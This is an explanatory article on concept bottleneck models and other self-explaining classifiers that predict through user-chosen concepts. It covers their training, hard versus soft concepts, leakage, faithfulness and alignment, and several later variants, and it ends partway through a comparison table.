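# Self-explaining models that predict through user-specified discrete concepts

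## What it means for a model to explain itself in chosen concepts

A self-explaining model is a machine-learning model whose explanation is part of the computation that produces its prediction. In the kind covered here, a person first chooses and names a set of properties, called concepts, that someone could check against the input, such as whether a bird has a striped chest or a knee X-ray shows a bone spur. The model estimates these properties and computes its prediction from the estimates. The explanation consists of the estimates and the weight each one carried in the prediction. The best-known family is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), named for the narrow layer of concept values between input and prediction.

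An ordinary image classifier has no layer of user-specified concepts. It maps pixels to a label through many unnamed internal numbers, so a radiologist who wonders whether it would still predict severe arthritis without the bone spur has no bone spur value to change.

### Two sparrows and three concepts

Suppose a birder wants a program that tells two sparrow species, A and B, apart in photographs, and picks three yes/no concepts: striped chest, warm-coloured eyebrow, crested head. (The species and all the numbers are invented.) An image network turns each photograph x into a vector of several hundred numbers. The space of all such vectors is the network's latent space. Photographs that the network treats alike lie close together in this space, but its individual coordinates need not match anything a birder could name. Another layer computes three values from the vector, one per concept.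 The network and this layer together form the concept encoder, g, which outputs the list of predicted concept values, ĉ = g(x). The hat distinguishes these predictions from the true values, c.

The label predictor, f, receives ĉ and nothing else. The whole model is therefore ŷ = f(g(x)), the form in which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, wrote it. Let f be a weighted sum:

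s = 1·(striped chest) + 2·(warm eyebrow) − 2·(crested head) − 1.5

The model predicts species A if s is positive and species B if s is negative. If g returns 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for a photograph, then s = 0.9 + 1.6 − 0.2 − 1.5 = 0.8, and the prediction is A. The birder can see from the sum that the eyebrow counted most, the chest helped and the crest hardly mattered. If a twig that looked like a crest had caused g to return 1.0 for the third concept, s would have been −1.0 and the prediction B. A birder who sees that the bird has no crest can replace that value with 0, which raises s to 1.0 and changes the prediction back to A. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention.

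### When the explanation arises, who picks the concepts, what passes through

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a model after training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from a self-interpretable network, which produces its prediction and explanation in the same pass, without an external explainer. The survey also lists synonyms for "self-interpretable", including "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design". Post-hoc methods are practical because they work on an already trained network without rebuilding it, but the explainer may describe the network wrongly.

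*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) rightly separates the question of whether a person specified the concepts or an algorithm discovered them from the question of when the explanation arises, because all four combinations exist. The clearest case of user-chosen concepts in a post-hoc method is the concept activation vector, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find the vector for stripes, the user collects photographs of striped things (some experiments needed only 30 pictures from a search engine) and a set of random photographs. The method feeds both sets through the trained network, records the activations at one layer, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular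 to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped group.

The method then moves the activations of a zebra photograph slightly in that direction and checks whether the network's zebra score rises. The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of zebra photographs for which it does. Any random set of pictures also yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the fit, typically 500 times with fresh random photographs, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5.

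*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a test in which 50 people had to tell whether a network relied on the object in an image or on a caption printed below it. With heat maps over the pixels, 52% got it right, about what guessing would achieve, while with TCAV scores they were almost always right. Still, a high score for stripes shows only that the zebra output is sensitive to the stripes direction. The paper notes that several concepts on a user's list may each be mildly related to a prediction while the decisive one is missing.

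In other post-hoc methods, an algorithm finds recurring directions in the latent space, and a person then names them from example images. Among self-explaining models, the 2018 self-explaining neural network (described below) discovers its concepts, while the CBM uses concepts the user specifies.

Models also differ in what g passes to f. *Hard* concepts are passed as 0 or 1. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes the usual method, which turns the encoder's raw score into a probability and then applies a threshold. *Soft* concepts skip the threshold, so f receives the probability or some other continuous score. In the sparrow example, a threshold of one half turns the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 into 1, 1 and 0, and s rises from 0.8 to 1.5. With three hard concepts, f has only eight possible inputs, and the birder could print its output for each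 on a card. Soft concepts allow a practically unlimited number of inputs, and a chest value of 0.62 may lead to a different species than one of 0.58.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that hard CBMs often lose accuracy on the final task, because binary concept values discard information that probabilities carry. Some of this information is legitimate uncertainty, such as when the chest is blurry in the image. But the probabilities may also carry information about the species that has nothing to do with the chest, a problem known as leakage.

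Many models that the literature describes in present-or-absent terms pass continuous values to f. Koh and colleagues used binary labels for their bird concepts, but in two of their three training schemes f receives logits, the unbounded scores from which the model would compute probabilities. Under the stricter definition of Kůr and colleagues, those versions belong to a broader class and are not bottleneck models. *AnyBottle* (2026) supports both binary and continuous values. It uses continuous values by default because they needed fewer concepts on every dataset tested, and keeps the binary option for users who want strict present/absent meanings. Since "discrete" can describe either the labels or the numbers that f receives, it helps to check which is meant.

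### Faithful, aligned, plausible

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what the model used to make its prediction, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers routinely conflate the two and that doing so is dangerous. Their example is a language system with an added text generator trained on explanations written by humans. The generator's output will sound like a good reason, but it need not match the system's actual computation. A judge who reads such a text beside a prediction of reoffending may mistake it for the model's reasoning.

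Models with named concepts also need *concept alignment*, which means that each concept unit represents the concept it is named after. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) describes the usual way to achieve this, which is to train each unit on human labels for its concept. An explanation can be faithful even when a unit is misaligned. Suppose most training photographs of species A come from reed beds, and the unit called "striped chest" has come to respond to the vertical lines of the reeds. The label predictor multiplies that unit's value by 1 and adds it to the sum, and the explanation is faithful because it reports exactly this. A birder would also find it plausible, because the bird in the picture does have a striped chest. The prediction is right but the unit's name is wrong, and nobody will notice until the model is given a photograph without reeds.

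Computer-vision researchers knew about this failure before CBMs had a name. In *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009) warned that a "wheel" detector trained on cars, buses and motorbikes may learn "metallic" instead. The true labels for the two attributes had a correlation of 0.71 in their training images, but only 0.17 in a second collection that included wooden carriages. On that second collection, the predictions of detectors trained in the ordinary way still had a correlation of 0.56. Choosing image features that separate cars with visible wheels from cars without them, and doing the same for other vehicles, reduced this correlation to 0.28.

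Alignment can fail completely without visibly reducing accuracy. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) studies CBMs that add a concept layer to a pretrained network with fixed weights, and replaces the learned concept directions with random ones. The models still reached competitive accuracy, because enough random projections of a latent vector preserve most of its information and the label predictor can learn to reconstruct it. If the latent vectors lie in an m-dimensional subspace and the original classifier is linear, m random "concepts" are enough to reproduce its output exactly. Even if these units were given bird names, the weights would correctly show how the model uses them, but the units themselves would mean nothing. Good accuracy on the final task is therefore no evidence that the concepts are sound.

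The reverse mismatch, where an explanation is accurate but unconvincing, is less worrying. If all three sparrow units are well aligned and f puts a weight of −2 on the crest, a birder who knows that both species raise their crown feathers when alarmed will doubt the explanation. Because the explanation is accurate, the birder's doubt correctly points to a bad rule.

Papers use the word "faithful" in different ways. Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept layer "faithful" when it predicts the true concept values as well as possible on the task's own data, which is alignment in the sense used here. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) counts both wrongly detected concepts and leakage as failures of faithfulness.

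The properties also need different tests. Alignment can be tested by comparing predicted with true concept values on images held back from training, as Koh and colleagues do, though they caution that the held-back images may share the reeds. Human judgement can't establish faithfulness because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, people who could tell whether an explanation matches a model's workings would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't establish it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, although the highlights have no connection to how it reached the answer. Faithfulness therefore has to be measured indirectly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes it as an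 open validation problem, because the measurements rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

Jacovi and Goldberg wrote that "inherently interpretable" is a claim until someone has verified it, and that models with this label should undergo the same tests as post-hoc methods. This applies to self-explaining models such as CBMs, whose architecture ensures that f has no input besides ĉ but does not determine what the numbers in ĉ stand for.

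### From attributes to bottlenecks

In image recognition, the idea of predicting through named properties dates from 2009. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, wanted to recognise animals for which they had no training images. They trained detectors for attributes such as shape and colour on images of other animals, then identified each new class from a person's description of it. Their dataset covered 50 animal classes and 85 attributes in more than 30,000 images. The same year, Farhadi and colleagues, working with 64 attributes and 20 kinds of object, found that named attributes were not always enough to tell objects apart. Even given the true attribute values, a simple classifier identified the object only 74% of the time, since cats and dogs, for instance, could share every attribute on the list. They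 added 1,000 machine-made attributes of the form "dogs have it but sheep do not". These helped separate the classes but had no names, so the system became more accurate but lost some of its readability.

Neural networks trained directly from pixels to labels soon overtook these systems, and Koh and colleagues trace to that episode the belief that concepts cost accuracy. Interest returned around 2018, when the work on concept activation vectors appeared at a conference and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) proposed the self-explaining neural network in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. They started from the linear model, which people can read because each input has a meaning, each coefficient states a contribution, and the contributions simply add up. Then they let the coefficients vary with the input and put concepts in place of raw pixels. With this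 section's symbols, the basic form is

ŷ = θ₁(x)·ĉ₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)·ĉₖ(x)

where k is small and θᵢ(x), the relevance of concept i, comes from a second network that looks at the same input. The explanation is the list of pairs (ĉᵢ, θᵢ).

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set three requirements for such explanations. *Explicitness* means that a person can understand them immediately. *Faithfulness* means that the relevances track true importance, which the researchers tested by setting one θᵢ to zero and comparing the drop in the predicted probability with the relevance the model had assigned. *Stability* means that similar inputs receive similar explanations. Post-hoc methods did badly on stability. Slight noise on a handwritten digit changed the predicted probability by at most 0.0001 but changed their explanations considerably. The self-explaining network gets its stability from a training penalty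 that discourages θ from shifting quickly as the concepts change, so the model behaves like a linear one near any given input. On handwritten digits, the strongest penalty they tried lowered accuracy only from 99.11% to 98.7%.

This design differs from a CBM in two ways. First, the relevances θ depend on the whole input, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola deliberately placed most of the model's capacity in them. Much of the computation can therefore happen in θ, outside the concepts, which is impossible in the sparrow classifier above because its weights are fixed at 1, 2 and −2. Second, the network learned its own concepts, which may not include the ones a user cares about, such as a bird's crest. One auxiliary loss made the concepts retain enough information to reconstruct the input, and another kept them sparse. A person then had to work out what each concept meant from the training images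 that activated it most. In the digit experiment, one concept "seems to be associated with diagonal strokes". Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledged that concepts would ideally come from experts, and offered learning as the fallback when no such knowledge is available.

Koh and colleagues (2020) instead let the user name the concepts before training. They tested this approach on a set of knee X-rays with ten clinical concepts and on the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB). CUB, described in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011), contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, which crowd workers labelled for 312 yes/no attributes such as the colour of the belly. Koh and colleagues used 112 of those attributes as concepts.

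*Concept Bottleneck Models* also tested whether networks learn the experts' concepts without being trained on concept labels, by fitting a linear readout for each concept to networks trained without those labels. On CUB, readouts from a standard network got 9.3% of concept values wrong, against 3.1% to 3.4% for the concept bottleneck models (CBMs). On the X-rays, the typical error was 0.68 for both a standard network and a self-explaining neural network from 2018, against 0.53 to 0.54 for the CBMs. By this measure, the concepts that the self-explaining network learned on its own were no closer to the radiologists' concepts than a standard network's internal representations were.

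## How the concepts are tied to the latent space

Networks do not reliably learn experts' concepts on their own, so a concept bottleneck model needs a training signal that makes each unit respond to the concept it is named after.

### Building the concept encoder

Koh and colleagues start from a backbone, an image network that already has useful weights from earlier training on other pictures. They used ResNet-18 for the knees and Inception-v3 for the birds, both standard designs. The backbone turns a picture x into a latent vector h(x). They then resize one layer to have one unit per concept. In the plainest version, unit j computes a weighted sum of the latent coordinates,

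ℓⱼ = wⱼ · h(x) + bⱼ

and the sigmoid function, σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), converts this logit into a probability. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of 2.2 becomes 0.9.

The weights wⱼ define a direction in the latent space, much as a concept activation vector does. But training a CBM usually moves the latent vectors too, until most birds with striped chests lie on one side of the boundary ℓⱼ = 0 and most other birds lie on the other side. Most CBMs use flat boundaries, but *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) uses a frozen backbone with a curved latent space and checks whether an image falls inside a concept's cone.

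Nothing in this arithmetic makes unit 1 mean "striped chest". The meaning comes from the *concept loss*, which compares each unit's output with a human label. For a yes/no concept the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If the chest is striped, an output of 0.9 costs 0.11 and an output of 0.1 costs 2.30. The knee concepts are grades, so there Koh and colleagues used the squared difference. A *task loss* scores the final prediction in the same way. Training works by gradient descent: it computes how the loss would change with each weight (the gradient), then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With both losses, the total for one picture is

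L = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

where L_Y is the task loss, L_C the concept loss and λ the weight between them. As λ approaches zero, the concept labels stop mattering and the result is an ordinary network with a narrow layer. As λ grows very large, the encoder learns from the concept labels alone. Koh and colleagues picked the λ that gave the best task accuracy while concept accuracy on validation images stayed high, which was 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds. When they tried 0.01 on the knees as well, the units matched the true concepts less closely, and replacing their outputs with the true values slightly *raised* the error. A model can thus have the right architecture and the right labels and still end up with loosely named units, because one number was too small.

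### Independent, sequential and joint training

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to use the two losses.

In *independent* training, the encoder g learns to predict concepts from pictures, and the label predictor f learns to predict the label from the true concept values. The label predictor receives g's predictions only after training. In *sequential* training, g learns in the same way, but f then learns from g's predictions, including its mistakes. In *joint* training, g and f learn at the same time from the combined loss above, so the encoder can adjust its concepts to suit the task.

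The table gives their errors on held-out images. The knee errors are root mean squared errors on grades from 0 to 3, and the bird errors are percentages of wrong answers.

| Model | Knee grade | Knee concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 (readout) | 17.5% | 9.3% (readout) |
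| Standard, without the narrow layer | 0.443 | – | 17.3% | – |
| Multitask network | 0.425 | – | 16.2% | – |

On the knee data, the bottleneck did not hurt performance, and sequential and joint training did slightly better than the standard network. On the bird data, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than six with the other two training methods. The multitask network was trained on the same concept labels but predicted concepts and species side by side, without requiring the species prediction to depend on the concepts. It had the lowest bird error of all the models. So the concept labels were useful, and the loss of accuracy came from forcing the whole prediction through 112 numbers.

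Joint training lowered the species error by more than four points compared with sequential training, but lowered the concept error by only 0.3 points. Better concept estimates may explain some of the improvement in species error, since one wrong attribute can make the model confuse two similar species. But joint training also lets the encoder adjust its logits in ways that improve species prediction without changing the yes/no answers, and the error rates aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

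*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) credits independent training with the strongest alignment between concepts and human meaning, but notes that f learns from clean annotations and then has to work with noisy predictions. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, this mismatch hurt performance only slightly on the knee task and not measurably on the bird task. However, independent and sequential training produce the encoder in the same way, as their nearly identical concept errors confirm, so any advantage in alignment must lie in f. Its weights refer to true concept values, so it copes better when a user supplies such values by hand.

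Why would a bottleneck ever beat an unconstrained network? Koh and colleagues analyse a simple case in which every relationship is linear, the input has d numbers, and the concepts and the label contain random noise with variances σ_C² and σ_Y². As the training set grows, the excess error of an independently trained bottleneck, divided by that of a standard model, is at most

((k/d) · σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

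With 1,000 inputs, ten concepts and a label whose noise variance is ten times that of the concepts, the ratio is 0.1. With equal noise it is about 0.5. Having few concepts with little noise helps because the model then has to estimate only k weights from the noisy label instead of d. The knee-image result is consistent with this, although that problem is not linear. The sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the standard network. The bird data showed no comparable reduction.

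### Turning a score into yes or no

Hard concepts are difficult to train jointly because the threshold outputs a 1 for any logit above zero. Suppose the crest logit is 0.30, so f receives a 1. If a small change in the weights moves the logit to 0.31, f still receives a 1, and neither the prediction nor the task loss changes. The gradient is zero at every logit except 0, where the output jumps and the gradient is undefined. The task loss therefore provides no direction for adjusting the encoder's weights.

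Independent and sequential training avoid this problem because the encoder learns only from the concept loss, which applies to the smooth probability, and the threshold can come afterwards. Even soft concepts cause a milder version of the problem, because the slope of the sigmoid is never more than 0.25 and shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident. When Koh and colleagues connected f to probabilities instead of logits, the species error of their joint bird model rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspect that the sigmoid's flattening made training harder.

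The model can also sample each concept as 0 or 1 according to its probability, rather than apply a threshold. A concept with a probability of 0.8 then comes out as 1 in about 80% of draws, and the final prediction is the average of f's output over the draws. An exact average for the birds would need all 2¹¹² combinations of concepts, about 5 × 10³³, so the model averages over a small number of samples. Sampling preserves the encoder's uncertainty but slightly weakens the guarantee, because the averaged prediction still varies smoothly with the probabilities even though f receives only bits.

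A coin toss has no useful gradient either, but there is a way round this. Tossing the coin is equivalent to drawing a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, adding the noise term log(u/(1 − u)) to the logit, and applying the threshold to the sum. The Gumbel-softmax relaxation, in its form for two values, replaces this last threshold with a sigmoid:

c̃ = σ((ℓ + log(u/(1 − u))) / τ)

The temperature τ controls how sharp the sigmoid is. For example, a logit of 1.39 corresponds to a probability of 0.8. If the draw is u = 0.3, the noise is −0.85 and the sum is 0.54. Then c̃ is 0.63 with τ = 1, 0.75 with τ = 0.5, and above 0.99, or nearly binary, with τ = 0.1. A small change in the logit changes c̃, so a gradient exists, but at low temperatures it varies widely between draws. With τ = 0.1, the slope is 0.05 for this draw and 2.5 for a draw that makes the sum zero.

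The *straight-through* method combines real bits with this gradient. In the forward pass, the model rounds c̃ and passes a 0 or 1 to f. In the backward pass, it ignores the rounding and uses the slope of c̃. The encoder therefore follows the gradient of a slightly different model from the one that made the prediction, which works in practice but has no guarantee. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) trains hard concepts jointly with this method, and *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* does the same while lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 during training.

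The price of using bits turns out to be modest. In the comparisons of *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, soft and hard models reached 67.5% and 67.3% on the birds, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the figures were 39.3% and 38.0%. (These bird accuracies are lower than Koh and colleagues' because the backbone was smaller, and accuracies from different papers are not comparable for that reason.)

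### When concepts depend on each other

Each unit in a standard CBM estimates its concept separately, so the probability of a whole list of concept values, given the picture, is the product of the individual probabilities. Real concepts, however, depend on each other. If an unclear photograph shows a bird whose main colour is yellow, its crown is probably yellow too, and an encoder that calculates the two separately may return combinations that no bird has.

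A stochastic CBM, the model of Vandenhirtz and colleagues, replaces the fixed logits with random ones that vary together:

η ~ N(μ(x), Σ(x)),  cⱼ ~ Bernoulli(σ(ηⱼ))

Here N is a multivariate normal distribution, μ(x) contains the usual logits, and Σ(x) is a covariance matrix that records how strongly each pair of logits moves together. The network predicts both from the picture. Bernoulli means the biased coin described above, so f still receives bits. If someone establishes the true value of some concepts, S, and the model assigns them the logits η′_S, the expected logits of the remaining concepts, R, shift to

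μ_R + Σ_RS · Σ_SS⁻¹ · (η′_S − μ_S)

Suppose the logits for "yellow body" and "yellow crown" each have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. Raising the body logit by 2 then raises the crown logit by 1.6. A standard concept bottleneck model would leave the crown logit unchanged.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues penalise the off-diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrix, which encode direct links between pairs of concepts, to stop the model from learning chance connections. They also tried one global matrix for the whole dataset, which was slightly less accurate but easier to inspect because a single chart shows all the learned dependencies. On CUB, the version with a separate matrix for each picture named the species correctly in 69.9% of cases, against 67.7% for a hard CBM, and concept accuracy rose from 95.0% to 95.2%. The average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency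 fell from 2.4% to 1.9%. An earlier design that predicts hard concepts one after another also captures dependence, but took about fifteen times as long to make predictions.

The covariance matrix becomes unwieldy as the concept list grows. For 112 concepts the network has to output 6,328 numbers per picture to describe it, and for the 892 concepts used with CIFAR-100 almost 400,000. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, which appeared in November 2026, describes dependence with a hidden category instead. Each of K latent classes stands for a typical combination of concepts, such as black wings with a black body, and the concepts are independent within a class:

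p(c | x) = Σₖ πₖ(x) · Πⱼ Bernoulli(cⱼ; pₖⱼ(x)),  pₖⱼ(x) = σ(μⱼ(x) + bₖⱼ)

The image determines the class weights πₖ(x) and a base logit μⱼ(x) for each concept j, and bₖⱼ adjusts this logit to the profile of class k.

The advantage is that learning the value of one concept updates the probabilities of the others exactly, by Bayes' rule. Suppose a picture is equally likely to show a sparrow from either of two latent classes, "boldly marked" and "plain". Boldly marked birds have a striped chest with probability 0.9 and a warm eyebrow with probability 0.8; for plain birds the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2. The probability of a warm eyebrow is therefore 0.5. If a birder confirms the striped chest, the class weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the probability of a warm eyebrow rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The stochastic CBM has no closed formula for this update, so it first has to search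 for a single logit to represent the birder's answer and then update the other concepts from that logit.

On CUB, the latent class model named 72.4% of species correctly, against 69.9% for the stochastic CBM and 67.3% for the hard CBM in the same set of runs. Concept accuracy was 96.1%. However, CUB favors this design because Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels. The dataset therefore contains at most 200 different label lists, and the hyperparameter search allowed up to 200 latent classes, so a model could almost store one profile per species. On CIFAR-10, where labels vary from picture to picture, the latent class model led the stochastic CBM by only 0.6 points. The latent classes still contribute on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Reducing their number from 200 to one lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy from 40.2% to 35.8%.

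### Scoring image, concepts and label together

Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, capture dependence by giving up the one-way calculation from picture to concepts to label. Their model assigns an energy to each combination of the three, where a lower energy means a better fit:

E(x, c, y) = E_class(x, y) + λ_c · E_concept(x, c) + λ_g · E_global(c, y)

Three small networks compute the three energy terms. The first measures how well the label fits the picture, the second how well the concepts fit the picture, and the third how well the concepts and label fit each other. To make a prediction, the model keeps its weights fixed and searches for the concepts and label with the lowest total energy. There are too many combinations to try them all, so it lets the values range between 0 and 1, improves them by gradient descent, and then rounds them. Because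 the rounding comes after the search, it needs no straight-through gradient.

On CUB, the energy-based model predicted all 112 concepts correctly for 71.3% of photographs, compared with 36.4% for a standard CBM and 39.6% for a concept embedding model (described below). Their accuracies per concept were much closer, at 97.3%, 96.4% and 96.5% respectively. High accuracy per concept is therefore a poor guide to how often a user will see a fully correct explanation.

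But the design changes what the explanation means. E_class links the picture directly to the label, creating a side channel that lets the model favour a species on grounds that no concept records. Once a species looks likely, E_global also pulls the concepts towards the usual list for that species. Because the concept labels are identical for every bird of a species, this is a very effective way to get all 112 concepts right, and the model predicted the species correctly in 81.2% of cases. However, some of the listed concepts may then be consequences of the prediction rather than reasons for it. Xu and colleagues note that correcting concepts raises class accuracy less than in a standard CBM, and they attribute this to the standard model's strict bottleneck, which theirs lacks.

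A later comparison was also less favourable to the energy-based model. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reran the official code with a smaller backbone, and the model reached 69.7% on the birds, about the same as the stochastic CBM. On CIFAR-10 it scored about the same as the latent class model on the final task (71.6% and 71.5%), but its concept probabilities were off by 10.9% on average, compared with 1.0% for the latent class model.

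### A vector for each concept

All these models describe a concept to the label predictor with one number or one bit. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, use a whole vector. For each concept i, the network computes a "present" vector cᵢ⁺(x) and an "absent" vector cᵢ⁻(x) from the picture. A scoring function looks at both and estimates the probability p̂ᵢ that the concept is present. The label predictor then receives the mixture

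ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ · cᵢ⁺(x) + (1 − p̂ᵢ) · cᵢ⁻(x)

If p̂ᵢ is 0.1 for the crest, the mixture is one tenth the "present" vector and nine tenths the "absent" one. A birder who sees a crest sets p̂ᵢ to 1, so the mixture becomes the "present" vector. To prepare the model for such corrections, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use RandInt, which replaces each concept's p̂ᵢ with the true value with a probability of 0.25 during training.

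Concept embedding models are designed to keep accuracy high when the concept list is incomplete. In an artificial task called Dot, each example contains two hidden arrows in a plane. The label says whether they point in roughly the same direction, and the two concepts say only which side of a fixed line each arrow is on. Someone who knew both concept values could get the label right only 75% of the time. On this task, concept embedding models outperformed models with one number or bit per concept by up to 45%. On a task with celebrity faces, where the concepts covered six of the eight attributes that determined the label, they also outperformed a network trained without concepts by 5%.

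The vectors therefore carry more information than whether their concepts are present. With 16 numbers per vector, 112 bird concepts become 1,792 numbers. And because cᵢ⁺ depends on the picture, f can still receive different "crest" vectors for two birds that both certainly have a crest. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as a way to pass on information the concepts do not capture without a separate side channel. This helps accuracy, but it is a problem for a reader of the explanation, because the explanation lists the probabilities p̂ᵢ while the prediction uses the vectors.

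Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that the vectors are still well aligned. To compute their concept alignment score, they group pictures with similar vectors and check whether the pictures in each group share the same true concept value. Concept embedding models scored as well as ordinary CBMs or better. Hybrid models, which place unnamed units beside the named ones, scored up to 25% lower on Dot. In a second experiment, they trained a concept embedding model on only 28 of the 112 bird concepts, then used a simple linear classifier to predict the other 84 from the learned vectors. The classifier was right 94.3% of the time, compared with 91.8% for a hybrid model.

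Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues count this as evidence of interpretability, but it also suggests that the names describe only part of what the vectors contain, since 28 named vectors reveal 84 properties that are not in their names. Correlations between bird attributes account for some of this, but the vectors for "has white wings" also cluster by species, both among white-winged birds and among the others. The alignment score does not penalise this extra content, because a cluster of white-winged birds of one species is still uniform in wing colour.

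Other researchers have found similar results. On CIFAR-10, Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that the concept embedding model had the lowest concept accuracy of the five models they tested (85.1%) but the highest accuracy on the final task (72.2%), and they suspect leakage is the reason. On CUB, its final-task accuracy was 69.6%, between those of the hard CBM and the stochastic CBM.

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tries to make the extra information explicit by adding unnamed residual variables to the stochastic CBM's joint normal distribution and passing them to the label predictor as bits alongside the named concepts. The covariance between the residuals and the concepts must be moderate. If the residuals are independent of the concepts, correcting a concept barely changes them and they may keep supporting the old prediction, but if the dependence is too strong, they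 largely repeat what the concepts already contain.

### Modelling how the picture came about

Concept labels can make a unit agree with its name on the training pictures, but they don't rule out that the unit also tracks something else. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) therefore define alignment more strictly in *GlanceNets*. They assume that underlying factors, such as an object's shape, colour and position, generate each picture, and that people understand some of these factors. A model's variables are aligned with the understandable factors if they meet two conditions. Each variable must depend on only one of these factors, whatever values the others take, and it must always rise or always fall as that factor increases. A variable that mixes hair colour with nose size fails the first condition, and one that is high for both very small and very large noses fails the second.

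Marconato and colleagues cite an earlier result that no method can guarantee even the first condition without some labels for the factors. This is a serious objection to models that learn their own concepts, including the self-explaining network of 2018. Labels for a small share of the examples can be enough.

A GlanceNet is built around a variational autoencoder, a generative model that compresses a picture into latent variables and then tries to redraw the picture from them. Its encoder produces two groups of variables. The first group, z_J, represents the chosen concepts and is the only one the label predictor uses. The second takes up whatever else is necessary to redraw the picture, such as the background. Training maximises

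log p(x | z) + log p(y | z_J) − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | y)) − γ · Ω(z, g)

averaged over the encoder's output. The first term rewards an accurate redrawing and the second a correct label. KL measures how far the encoder's distribution q is from a reference distribution for the class, and this term encourages the variables to separate the factors. The last term, Ω, is the concept loss: it penalises disagreement with the human labels g. The weights β and γ set the strength of the two penalties. Compared with a CBM, the extra demand to redraw the picture gives the background somewhere to go besides the concept units.

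Marconato and colleagues measure alignment by fitting a linear map from the learned variables to the true factors and checking how widely its weights spread. The score is high if each variable has weight on only one factor. In their experiments, GlanceNets with concept labels were about as accurate as other leading concept-based models and better aligned.

The second part of Marconato and colleagues' work concerns unfamiliar pictures. It starts from an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, who trained two concept units to recognise the handwritten digits 4 and 5. When the units received digits they had not been trained on, such as 3 and 8, their outputs could be used to tell odd digits from even ones far better than chance. Marconato and colleagues attribute this to a difference between training and use. Some factors never vary during training, so the units do not learn to ignore them. More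 labels for 4 and 5 do not help and may make the problem worse, because units that match those digits more closely also provide more information about how similar another digit is to them.

Marconato and colleagues address the leak by having the model reject unfamiliar pictures. A GlanceNet stores a typical point in the latent space for each class, and it rejects a picture that lies too far from all of these points or that it cannot reconstruct well. In their illustration, a model trained on 4s and 5s rejects a 3 for the first reason and an 8 for the second. They report that this prevents the leak in their tests. The method doesn't change what the units respond to, so the protection depends on detecting that a picture is unfamiliar. It would not help with the reed beds, because a sparrow among reeds looks just like the training photographs. Preventing that error depends entirely on whether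 the alignment itself succeeded.

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) calls GlanceNets the only concept-based model, to its authors' knowledge, that explicitly optimises for alignment, but it raises two objections. An explanation has to match the vocabulary of the person reading it, which may differ from the data-generating factors that a GlanceNet aligns its variables with. A GlanceNet also needs a moderate number of concept annotations.

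### Bits, probabilities or vectors

The models differ most in what they hand to the label predictor, and in whether the picture can influence the label by another route.

| Model | What the label predictor receives | Route outside the named concepts |
|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent training | True values in training, predicted values in use | None |
| CBM, sequential or joint training on CUB | Logits | None |
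| Soft CBM with a sigmoid | Probabilities | None |
| Hard, stochastic and latent class CBMs | Bits | None |
| Residual stochastic CBM | Bits for concepts and for unnamed variables | The unnamed variables |
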